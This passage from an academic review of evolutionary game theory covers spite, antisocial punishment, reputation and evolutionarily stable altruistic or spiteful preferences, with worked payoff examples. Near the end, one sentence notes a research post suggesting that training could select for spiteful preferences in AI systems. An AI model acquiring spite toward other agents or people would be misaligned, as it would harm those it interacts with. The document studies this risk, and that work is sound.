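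The Moran process was the most favourable to cooperation. When selection was weak, with the game contributing between 0.5 and 5 per cent of fitness, cooperators dominated almost half of the time. With stronger selection, this fell to about a quarter. Payoff differences over a whole takeover probably explain the result. On average, cooperators earn about 1.5 more than the destructive agents they replace, while defectors earn only 0.4 more than the cooperators they replace. Under weak selection, cooperators are therefore much better at taking over from destructive agents than defectors are at taking over from cooperators.

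Chance can start the cycle even when destructive agents do no damage. Non-participants and defectors then earn the same, so non-participants occasionally take over by drift. Cooperators displace them but soon give way to defectors. Requejo and colleagues observed such episodes, but only rarely.

### When constructive agents end the cycle

*Constructive agents nullify the ability of destructive agents to foster cooperation* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2024) adds agents who also stay out and earn nothing, but give a benefit to the participants. On their own, these constructive agents do not prevent defection. If each adds d₂ to the project, a lone defector among them earns (n − 1)d₂ while they earn nothing, so defectors take over.

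Dong and colleagues find that when both kinds of agent are present, cooperation persists through the cycle if the damage d₁ exceeds the benefit d₂. If the benefit is larger, the cycle ends and defectors prevail.

They explain this by merging the two kinds of agent into one, which works here, as in the two-player games, because both earn the same. Mutation produces them at the same rate and gradually makes them equally common. The average agent then does damage of

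(d₁ − d₂)/2,

and this value replaces d in the invasion tests. With d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.2, the average damage is 0.1, so destructive and constructive agents together can still displace defectors. With d₂ = 0.6, the average agent adds 0.1 to the project instead, and defectors earn more than the agents in any mixture of the two.

An earlier version of the work, *The dual role of constructive agents in public goods games*, claimed that constructive agents could amplify the effect of destructive ones. The revision drops this claim and concludes that they leave the effect unchanged as long as d₂ is below d₁. The invasion tests support a limited form of the earlier claim. With n = 5, r = 3 and d₁ = 0.8, destructive agents alone do too much damage for cooperators to return, which would require r above 4.2. Adding constructive agents with d₂ = 0.2 reduces the average damage to 0.3 and the required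 r to 2.2, which makes the cycle possible. Most of this improvement comes from dilution, because agents with no effect on anyone (d₂ = 0) would already lower the required r to 2.6.

Such harmless non-participants could also end the cycle. As in the two-player games, if doing damage reduced the actor's own payoff even slightly, they would displace all destructive agents except the few that mutation reintroduces. With little damage being done, non-participants would have almost no advantage over defectors, and defectors would dominate unless chance or mutation occasionally restarted the cycle. In large populations, the joker effect therefore depends on weak spite and would disappear if doing damage substantially reduced the actor's payoff.

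## Punishment of defectors and punishment of cooperators

Destructive agents damage everyone who takes part in a game, and marked harmers attack anyone without their mark. Punishers choose targets by their behaviour, giving up k of their own payoff to take h from a partner who has just acted in a certain way. Punishing partners who did not help is prosocial, and punishing those who did is antisocial.

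Antisocial punishment is common in some places. In *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, Rand and Nowak (2011) reanalysed a public goods experiment that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had run in 16 cities. In 11 of them, including Boston and Seoul, people who had contributed less than the punisher were more likely to be punished than people who had contributed as much or more. In the other five, including Minsk and Muscat, the difference was not statistically significant.

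### Cooperators who punish and cooperators who do not

*Reward and Punishment in Minigames* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) studies pairs who each decide whether to pay c to give the partner b, and then whether to punish a partner who gave nothing. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, h = 3 and k = 1. When nobody defects, there is nobody to punish, so cooperators who would punish and those who wouldn't both earn b − c = 2, and every mix of the two is a rest point.

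Not every point on the line is stable. If punishers make up a share p of the cooperators, a rare defector earns b − hp, which is less than the cooperators earn only if

p > c/h.

Here punishers must make up more than a third. In that range selection removes the defectors, but the population does not return to the same point on the line. While defectors are present, punishers pay to punish them and plain cooperators do not, so p falls. If defectors arrive at a small share ε, p has fallen by about

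k p(1 − p) ε / (hp − c)

by the time they are gone. For an incursion of 1 per cent, that is 0.5 percentage points at p = 50 per cent and 1.2 points at p = 40 per cent. The loss grows near the threshold because defectors take longer to disappear there.

Between incursions by defectors, p changes only by chance. Once it is below a third, the next defectors to appear take over. Rare cooperators cannot then invade, because a plain cooperator loses 1 in each encounter with a defector and a punishing one loses 2. Sigmund and colleagues conclude that defection wins in the long run, through the same drift that undermines fairness in the ultimatum game.

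Larger groups slow the process. In the public goods version, Hauert and colleagues find that the threshold is

p = (n − r)c / [hn(n − 1)],

where n is the group size and r the multiplier. With r = 1.5, c = 4 and h = 2, it is 35 per cent in groups of five and 19 per cent in groups of ten, because every punisher in a group fines each defector. The way individuals learn matters too. If they always copy a better earner, instead of copying with a probability proportional to the difference, the stable stretch offers no protection at all. In the examples that Hauert and colleagues give, every population that starts with defectors and both kinds of cooperator then goes straight to defection.

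Biologists and economists call plain cooperators second-order free riders, because they benefit from punishment without contributing to it. A central institution avoids this problem by charging every participant a fee to fund punishment. *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (Sasaki 2013) shows that moderate penalties of this kind lead to cooperation from any mixed starting population if people can also stay out of the game.

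### Adding defectors who punish cooperators

Armao extends the game to defectors who punish cooperators, here called antisocial defectors. With the same numbers, and leaving out plain cooperators for now, the payoffs are

| | meets a punishing cooperator | meets a plain defector | meets an antisocial defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishing cooperator** | 2 | −2 | −5 |
| **Plain defector** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
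| **Antisocial defector** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The cooperative corner is stable, since residents earn 2 while a rare plain defector earns 0 and a rare antisocial one earns −1. This holds whenever the fine h exceeds the cost of helping c. By the edge formula, cooperators take over from plain defectors if they start above

(c + k) / (h + k),

which is 50 per cent, and from antisocial defectors if they start above

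(c + k + h) / [2(h + k)],

which is 62.5 per cent.

Heavier fines help cooperators much more against plain defectors than against antisocial ones. If h rises to 30, the threshold against plain defectors falls to 6.5 per cent, but the threshold against antisocial defectors only falls to 51.6 per cent and can never go below half. Cooperators and antisocial defectors can impose the same fines on each other, so raising the fine favours neither, and the larger group wins.

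When all three types are present, the boundary between the two basins of attraction is a straight line for these payoffs. Punishing cooperators take over if their share exceeds

0.5 + z/3,

where z is the share of antisocial defectors. They win from 19 per cent of all starting populations.

If cooperators die out, the population ends on the edge between the two kinds of defector. Antisocial defectors have no one to punish there, so both types earn 0 and the edge is another line of rest points. Whenever cooperators are present, antisocial defectors earn less than plain defectors, by k times the cooperators' share, so selection never favours them. They persist only because selection between the two types stops once cooperators are gone.

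When plain cooperators are included again, drift among cooperators eventually lets defectors invade, as before. Drift among defectors never lets cooperators invade, because a rare cooperator of either kind loses in every encounter, whatever the mix of defectors. Armao analysed the full set of eight strategies, which includes types that punish their own kind, and found no evolutionarily stable strategy. Every equilibrium with more than two strategies was unstable in 100,000 random sets of payoffs. With mutation, the population ends up as a drifting mix of plain and antisocial defectors.

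### Punishment when relative payoff matters

In some earlier models, selection favoured punishing cooperators because punishment also lowers a competitor's payoff. Nakamaru and Iwasa studied such a model, in which low-scoring individuals are more likely to be replaced, but left out strategies that punish cooperators. Armao shows that, under weak selection, the model is equivalent to the replicator equation with each payoff aᵢⱼ replaced by zaᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ, where z is now the number of partners each individual has. Apart from the speed of change, this is Morgan and Steiglitz's equation with α = 1/z, so selection favours indiscriminate harm when h exceeds zk.

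With four partners and c = k = 1, Nakamaru and Iwasa found three ranges of payoffs in which cooperators who punish were the only type that no other could invade. Once all eight strategies were available, the only such type was defectors who punish everyone. The relative advantage that supported prosocial punishment supports any punishment, including punishment of cooperators.

Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki extended the analysis to a lattice in 2010. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, by Hauser, Nowak and Rand, reports that the 2010 study found that antisocial punishment prevents cooperative mutants from invading defectors on a lattice under the same replacement rule. Powers, Taylor and Bryson likewise found that prosocial punishment is much less effective in a population divided into groups if defectors can punish too (*Punishment can promote defection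 in group-structured populations*, 2012).

### Punishment when players can opt out

Rand and Nowak add punishment to the public goods game with loners. Each strategy specifies whether to cooperate, defect or stay out, and whether to punish players who make each of those three choices, which makes 24 strategies. The population has 100 members who meet in groups of five, and mutation is rare. The table gives the average percentage of each type over 100,000 random sets of payoffs.

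| | No punishment | Cooperators can punish defectors | Anyone can punish anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 33.7 | 86.8 | 33.6 |
| **Defectors** | 18.4 | 5.6 | 29.6 |
| **Loners** | 47.9 | 7.6 | 36.7 |

Without punishment, the population cycles from cooperators to defectors to loners and back. If only cooperators can punish, the cycle usually stops at cooperators. If all three types can punish, it can stop at any of them, because each type can punish the one that would otherwise replace it. The three most common strategies are loners who punish only cooperators (21.8 per cent), cooperators who punish only defectors (21.3 per cent) and defectors who punish only loners (20.0 per cent). Strategies that punish cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population, and loners account for about four fifths of that share.

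Strong punishment does not sustain cooperation in this model. Cooperation did best when contributions were highly productive and punishment was almost harmless. In the sets of payoffs where cooperators averaged more than 65 per cent of the population, a punishment reduced its target's payoff by only 0.11 on average, compared with 7.45 across all sets. A contribution was 1.

The model predicts that people who would rather stay out will contribute little when they have to play, and will punish those who contribute a lot. Rand and Nowak tested this online. In one experiment, 73 people chose between taking $0.50 and playing a public goods game, and then all of them played a compulsory game. Those who had taken the money contributed less in the compulsory game. In another, with 196 people, the compulsory game ended with a chance to punish, and those who had opted out earlier spent more on punishing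 full contributors. Both results fit the model, but Rand and Nowak accept that other explanations are possible. For example, someone who distrusts strangers might also take the sure payment and then contribute little.

The result depends heavily on how loners take part in punishment. Hauser and colleagues cite García and Traulsen's 2012 finding that selection can favour cooperation again if loners can neither punish nor be punished. Hauser and colleagues then tested this with frequent mutation, which keeps every strategy present. Under these conditions, cooperators in the full game are punished as often as defectors, and the effects of punishment on the two cancel out. Exempting loners no longer helps cooperation, because punishment lowers the payoffs of cooperators and defectors but not those of loners.

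In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) later found that individuals can evolve to coordinate their punishment, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits the stability of the resulting institutions.

### Reputation

In all of these models, nobody knows in advance whether a partner punishes. Sigmund and colleagues instead let cooperators learn, with probability μ, that a partner never punishes, in which case they withhold their gift. Plain cooperators now lose μb in each encounter with another cooperator, even when there are no defectors. This breaks the tie in favour of punishers, and the line of rest points disappears. For any positive μ, the corner of punishing cooperators becomes asymptotically stable. The all-defector corner also stays stable, so the outcome depends on the starting shares.

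Defectors may also give in to a partner whom they know to be a punisher. If they do so with probability ν, a punisher among defectors gains b with probability ν and pays k otherwise. Punishing then pays if

ν > k / (b + k),

which is 25 per cent with b = 3 and k = 1. Above this value the all-defector population is no longer stable, and prosocial punishment can spread from rarity.

*Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) reaches the same threshold for large populations in a model that includes antisocial punishment. One player decides whether to help, and the other can punish helpers, non-helpers, everyone or nobody. Some of the first players are opportunists, who help a partner known to punish only non-helpers and refuse to help any other partner whose reputation they know. With b = 4 and k = 1, players must know their partner's reputation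 at least 20 per cent of the time.

In simulations with 80 individuals, few players helped when interactions were anonymous, and antisocial punishment drifted to substantial levels. Above the threshold, players almost immediately began punishing only non-helpers, and cooperation followed, even when the population started with only antisocial defectors. Drift first replaced these defectors with opportunists who did not punish, and prosocial punishers could then invade. A reputation for punishing helpers brings no benefit, because nobody responds to it by helping. Cooperation can still break down if plain cooperators drift in and let defectors follow, but this is rare. The threshold rises with group size, so reputation works less well in large groups.

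Hilbe and Traulsen therefore attribute the antisocial punishment in Rand and Nowak's model to anonymity. They suggest that antisocial punishment in repeated experiments may be retaliation by people who were punished. But Rand and Nowak point to experiments in several countries where explicit retaliation cannot explain how often people punished cooperators. Reputation explains why people might learn to punish only defectors, but it does not explain those results.

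### How plain defectors can protect cooperators

In the three-strategy game, plain defectors free-ride on antisocial defectors because they gain just as much from the decline of cooperators without giving up any payoff to punish them. This can help cooperators. When 60 per cent of the population are punishing cooperators, cooperation disappears if the rest are all antisocial defectors, but takes over if plain defectors make up more than 10 per cent of the population.

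The effect can be much stronger when individuals have fixed neighbours. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) place plain cooperators, punishing cooperators, plain defectors and antisocial defectors on a square grid. Each individual plays a public goods game in five overlapping groups of five and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. With a multiplier of 3.8, clusters of cooperators survive even without punishment, and antisocial punishment has little effect. With a multiplier of 3, cooperators need punishment to survive, but punishing cooperators still lose to antisocial defectors when only those two types are present, whatever the fine and the cost of punishing.

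Adding plain defectors can reverse this result. Near punishing cooperators, plain defectors earn more than antisocial defectors because they do not lose payoff by punishing, so they spread into antisocial territory. Punishing cooperators then displace the plain defectors from behind. A thin layer of plain defectors therefore surrounds the cooperators and separates them from the antisocial defectors. Once the antisocial defectors are gone, the cooperators take over this layer too.

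Szolnoki and Perc placed two clusters of punishing cooperators among antisocial defectors, who punish cooperators. The large cluster bordered the antisocial defectors directly and shrank. The small cluster was separated from them by a layer of defectors who did not punish, and it grew until it filled the grid.

If the cost of punishing is too high relative to the fine, defectors take over. If the cost is fairly low, the three types replace one another in a cycle. Antisocial defectors displace punishing cooperators, who displace plain defectors, who displace antisocial defectors wherever cooperators are near. Within the cycle, a higher cost increases plain defectors' advantage over antisocial defectors, but it benefits punishing cooperators most, because they displace plain defectors.

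In these simulations, cooperators on a grid of 640,000 individuals with a random start nearly died out before one cluster began to grow. Szolnoki and Perc regard losses on smaller grids as misleading and suggest that such losses affected the lattice results from 2010. Their point is reasonable for judging which outcome is stable in a very large population, but a real community of a few hundred people could easily lose its last punishing cooperators before a protected cluster formed.

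### When punishment counts as spite

Punishment initially lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the target. By Hamilton's definitions, it is spite if the punisher does not regain its lost payoff within its lifetime, whether or not the target deserved punishment. Armao uses "spite" more narrowly, for punishing helpers and non-helpers alike, as do Hilbe and Traulsen.

Without reputation, a cooperator that punishes a defector never recovers the payoff k it loses by punishing, so the punishment is spiteful towards the defector. It also benefits other cooperators by making defectors rarer. With enough reputation, the punisher gains more from later partners' help than it loses by punishing, so punishing is selfish.

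Punishment protects each type from invaders, which is why Rand and Nowak call it self-interested, but it is not in the individual punisher's interest. A loner that leaves the punishing to other loners gets the same protection without the cost. In a population of 100, the harm to the punished player would have to be 99 times the cost to improve the punisher's relative position, and in their model it was at most five times the cost. Punishing a cooperator is therefore spite in that model, even though the strategy is common.

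## Selection on altruistic and spiteful preferences

Every type so far has followed a fixed rule for acting. Individuals who adjust to their partners may instead inherit a preference. Economists study this case with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, traces to Frank and to Güth and Yaari. Each player inherits a weight θ on its partner's payoff and chooses the action that maximises its own payoff plus θ times the partner's. A player is altruistic if θ is positive, spiteful if it is negative, and selfish if it is zero. Reproduction, however, depends only on the player's own material payoff.

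The replicator equation still applies, with weights as the competing types. When two players meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, where each player's action is the best reply to the other's given their weights. Each player's material payoff at that equilibrium is one entry in the payoff matrix.

### Actions that reinforce or offset each other

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that the answer to their question depends on how the players' actions interact. In their game, a player who chooses x against a partner who chooses y earns

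x(κy + m − x),

where m is positive and κ lies between −1 and 1. If κ is positive, the partner's effort makes one's own effort more productive. If it is negative, the partner's effort makes it less productive, as when two people fish in the same lake. According to Alger, Bester and Güth considered only weights between 0 and 1, and Bolle and Possajennikov later extended the analysis to negative ones.

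A player with weight θ chooses

x = m/2 + (1 + θ)κy/2.

The player therefore changes x by s = (1 + θ)κ/2 when its partner raises y by one unit. This response gives a preference for helping or harming its selective advantage.

Suppose everyone has weight θ and a newcomer's weight is slightly higher, which leads it to act a little differently. Each extra unit of effort changes the partner's payoff by κx. Players with weight θ already push their effort to the point where another unit would change their own payoff by −θκx. But the partner also responds by s units, and that changes the newcomer's payoff by sκx. The two effects cancel when θ = s, so the stable weight solves θ = (1 + θ)κ/2:

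θ = κ/(2 − κ).

The stable weight has the same sign as κ. At κ = 0.5 it is 1/3, and at κ = −0.5 it is −1/5. Alger reports that the signs also match in other smooth games with a unique equilibrium for each pair of players, provided each player's action always affects the other's payoff and the actions either always reinforce or always offset each other.

### Three weights in one population

Take κ = 0.5 and m = 1, and let altruistic, selfish and spiteful players have weights of 1/3, 0 and −1/3. Two altruists each choose x = 0.75 and earn 0.75 × (0.375 + 1 − 0.75) = 0.469. A selfish player who meets an altruist chooses 0.682, the altruist chooses 0.727, and the selfish player earns 0.465. The full matrix is

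| | meets altruistic | meets selfish | meets spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 0.4688 | 0.4463 | 0.4256 |
| **Selfish** | 0.4649 | 0.4444 | 0.4253 |
| **Spiteful** | 0.4542 | 0.4367 | 0.4200 |

An all-altruist population is stable because selfish and spiteful newcomers both earn less than the residents. An all-selfish population is a saddle point because altruists can invade it but spiteful players cannot. Altruists and selfish players can both invade an all-spiteful population. Altruists earn the most against every type, so there are no mixed equilibria and altruists take over any population that includes them.

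A selfish player who meets an altruist earns more than the altruist does, 0.465 against 0.446. Altruists still spread among selfish players, because 0.446 is more than the 0.444 that selfish players earn from each other. In the additive game, by contrast, altruists always lost.

This advantage is so small that altruists would need about 2,200 units of time to grow from 1 per cent to half of an otherwise selfish population. A lone altruist raises its partners' payoffs by more than its own, so it earns more than the selfish residents only if the population has at least 13 members.

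A player can earn less by being more altruistic. If everyone gave the other player's payoff a weight of 1, each would earn 0.5, the most that two players choosing the same action can get. But a selfish newcomer would earn 0.51, so selection would reduce the weight.

### Spite at the lake

Alger uses the fishing case, with κ = −0.5 and m = 10, to show how spite can spread. Two selfish players each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. A player who puts a weight of −1/2 on the partner's payoff fishes harder because it values the partner's loss. It chooses an effort of 4.52, the selfish partner cuts back to 3.87, and the spiteful player earns 16.02.

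However, spite this strong cannot take over the population, because two such players earn 14.81 each, while a selfish player who meets one earns 14.98. If these are the only two types, the population settles at about 13 per cent spiteful players. An entirely spiteful population is stable at a weight of −1/5, where each player earns 15.6, less than in the selfish population.

A spiteful preference can also lead a player to withhold help. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Appendix to The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, analyse a public good to which each player contributes less when the other contributes more. A spiteful player contributes less, so a selfish partner contributes more. The stable weight is again −1/5, and the average payoff falls from 9.90 to 9.45.

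These preferences are not altruistic or spiteful in Hamilton's sense. The spiteful fisher harms its partner but gets a higher payoff than it would as a selfish player, so Hamilton would call its behaviour selfish. Likewise, an altruist in the stable population would get a lower payoff if it became selfish, because its partners would respond with less effort.

### What happens when preferences are hidden

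The main objection to these results is that they require partners to respond to a player's preferences, which partners may be unable to observe. Suppose players in the κ = 0.5 game know only which preferences are common in the population. Selfish residents then choose 0.667 against everyone. A rare altruist chooses 0.722 and earns 0.441, less than the residents' 0.444. In an altruistic population, residents choose 0.75 even against a selfish newcomer, who earns 0.473 while they earn 0.469. Unobservable preferences therefore make the all-altruist population unstable and the all-selfish one stable.

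This also holds more generally. Alger reviews several proofs that when individuals in a large population meet at random and cannot observe each other's preferences, selfish preferences are stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed that when preferences are observable, some other preference can invade a selfish population in almost any smooth game.

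Akdeniz and van Veelen show the same reversal in the ultimatum game. If proposers cannot see which offers a responder would reject, selection favours accepting low offers, as it did when players met at random. If proposers can see the lowest offer a responder will accept, those who offer exactly that amount do best, and responders with higher minimums then spread. A visible commitment to reject low offers benefits the responder, but a responder who could reconsider after receiving a low offer would gain by accepting it.

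Players may not need to observe each other's preferences, though. Alger points out that the formula for x also describes a negotiation rule like those studied by the biologists McNamara, Gasson and Houston, in which each individual responds to its partner's last move until both actions settle. If the payoffs come mainly from these settled actions, the partner's response gives the same advantage as observed preferences. The objection is therefore strongest for brief encounters between strangers and weaker for relatives or neighbours who have time to adjust to each other.

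Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the indirect argument to trained AI systems in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They expect training to select for such preferences more readily where agents can observe them.

### Altruists and enviers in a hidden contest

Altruism and spite can support each other even when preferences are hidden, as long as no selfish type is present. *Altruism and Envy in Contests* (Konrad, 2002) considers two players who compete for a prize. The player who spends more effort wins, and both lose the effort they spend. Altruists make less effort because they get some satisfaction when the other player wins, while envious players make more because they suffer when the other wins.

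Each type does better when the other is common. Envious players can easily beat altruists, but they waste much effort against each other. Suppose the prize is worth 100, altruists put a weight of 0.2 on the other's prize, and envious players put a weight of −0.3 on it. Ignoring the minus sign, the altruists' stable share is the envious weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is 60 per cent. Everyone then earns 6 on average, whereas selfish players would compete away the whole value of the prize and earn nothing.

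This mixture is stable when only altruists and envious players are present, but selfish players can invade it. In the mixture, altruists spend at most 48 and envious players always spend more. A selfish player who spends 48 therefore beats every altruist, loses to every envious player and earns 0.6 × 100 − 48 = 12, twice what the residents earn. Konrad acknowledges that selfish players would then take over completely, which would bring everyone's payoff back to zero.

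### Preferences under assortment

If individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance, selfishness is no longer stable, even when preferences are hidden. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) finds that the stable type combines selfishness with a kind of morality. This type gives a weight of 1 − r to its actual payoff and r to the payoff it would earn if its partner acted as it does, where r is the degree of assortment.

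In Bester and Güth's game, this type makes the same choices as an altruist with θ = r. With κ = 0.5, m = 1 and r = 1/3, everyone chooses 0.75, the same action as with observable preferences and no assortment.

When preferences are observable as well, both effects matter. Balancing an entrant's gains and losses as before, but allowing for encounters with its own type, gives

θ = (r + s)/(1 + rs).

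At r = 1/4, the stable weight is about 0.59 if κ = 0.5 and exactly zero if κ = −0.5. In the second case, the advantage of helping one's own type cancels the advantage of making others hold back. If actions do not interact, s is zero and the stable weight is r, as Hamilton's rule suggests.

Whether selection favours morality over ordinary altruism is disputed. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, show that when a game has no equilibrium of the kind Alger and Weibull allow, there are no payoffs to compare, and the moral type counts as stable by default under Alger and Weibull's definition. If players can choose at random between actions, the result depends on what a moral player imagines its partner copying. If it imagines the partner copying the action drawn, then in the paper's example altruists earn more than moral players whenever the two behave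 differently. If it imagines the partner copying the probabilities and making a separate draw, moral players resist invasion, but all of their equilibria are also equilibria for altruists.

Altruists can still have bad equilibria that moral players do not. In the earlier stag hunt, where a hare is worth 1 and a shared stag 4, an altruist surrounded by hare hunters has no reason to switch, since hunting stag alone helps nobody. A moral player with r above 1/4 switches because it values the stag it would catch if its partner did the same. With that much assortment, rare stag hunters meet each other often enough to earn more than 1 on average, so they can invade a population of hare hunters.

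### Can more altruism make everyone worse off?

Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, compares populations in which everyone has the same weight, rather than individuals with different weights competing within one population, as above. A higher shared weight does not necessarily raise the payoff at equilibrium, because changing everyone's preferences also changes how they respond to each other.

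In the stag hunt, for example, selfish players earn 1 each at the threshold equilibrium, where everyone hunts stag with probability 1/4. If players give their partner's payoff a weight of 1/3, the threshold falls to 3/16, because they also value what the partner gains from a joint hunt. At this new equilibrium, everyone hunts stag less often and earns 0.95.

But populations move away from the threshold, so when it is lower, more of them end up hunting stag, where everyone earns 4. Milchtaich proves that when the weight rises gradually and the equilibrium moves with it, payoffs rise or stay the same if the equilibria are stable, and fall if they are unstable in a correspondingly strong sense. In Bester and Güth's game the equilibria are stable, and payoffs rise from 0.420 to 0.444 to 0.469 as the common weight goes from −1/3 to 0 to 1/3.

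For matrix games, "stable" here means being an ESS, and asymptotic stability under the replicator equation is not enough. Milchtaich shows this with a cyclic game whose payoff rows are (0, 3, −2), (−2, 0, 2) and (1, −1, 0). The product of the gains (6) exceeds the product of the losses (4), so every population with all three strategies spirals in to the interior equilibrium. This equilibrium is not an ESS, because strategies 1 and 3 earn a negative total when they meet. The equilibrium payoff is 0.069 when players are selfish, 0.062 when everyone puts a weight of 0.2 on others' payoffs, and 0.038 when the weight is 0.4. The equilibrium remains asymptotically stable throughout, so greater concern for others can leave everyone worse off even in a population that settles at equilibrium.
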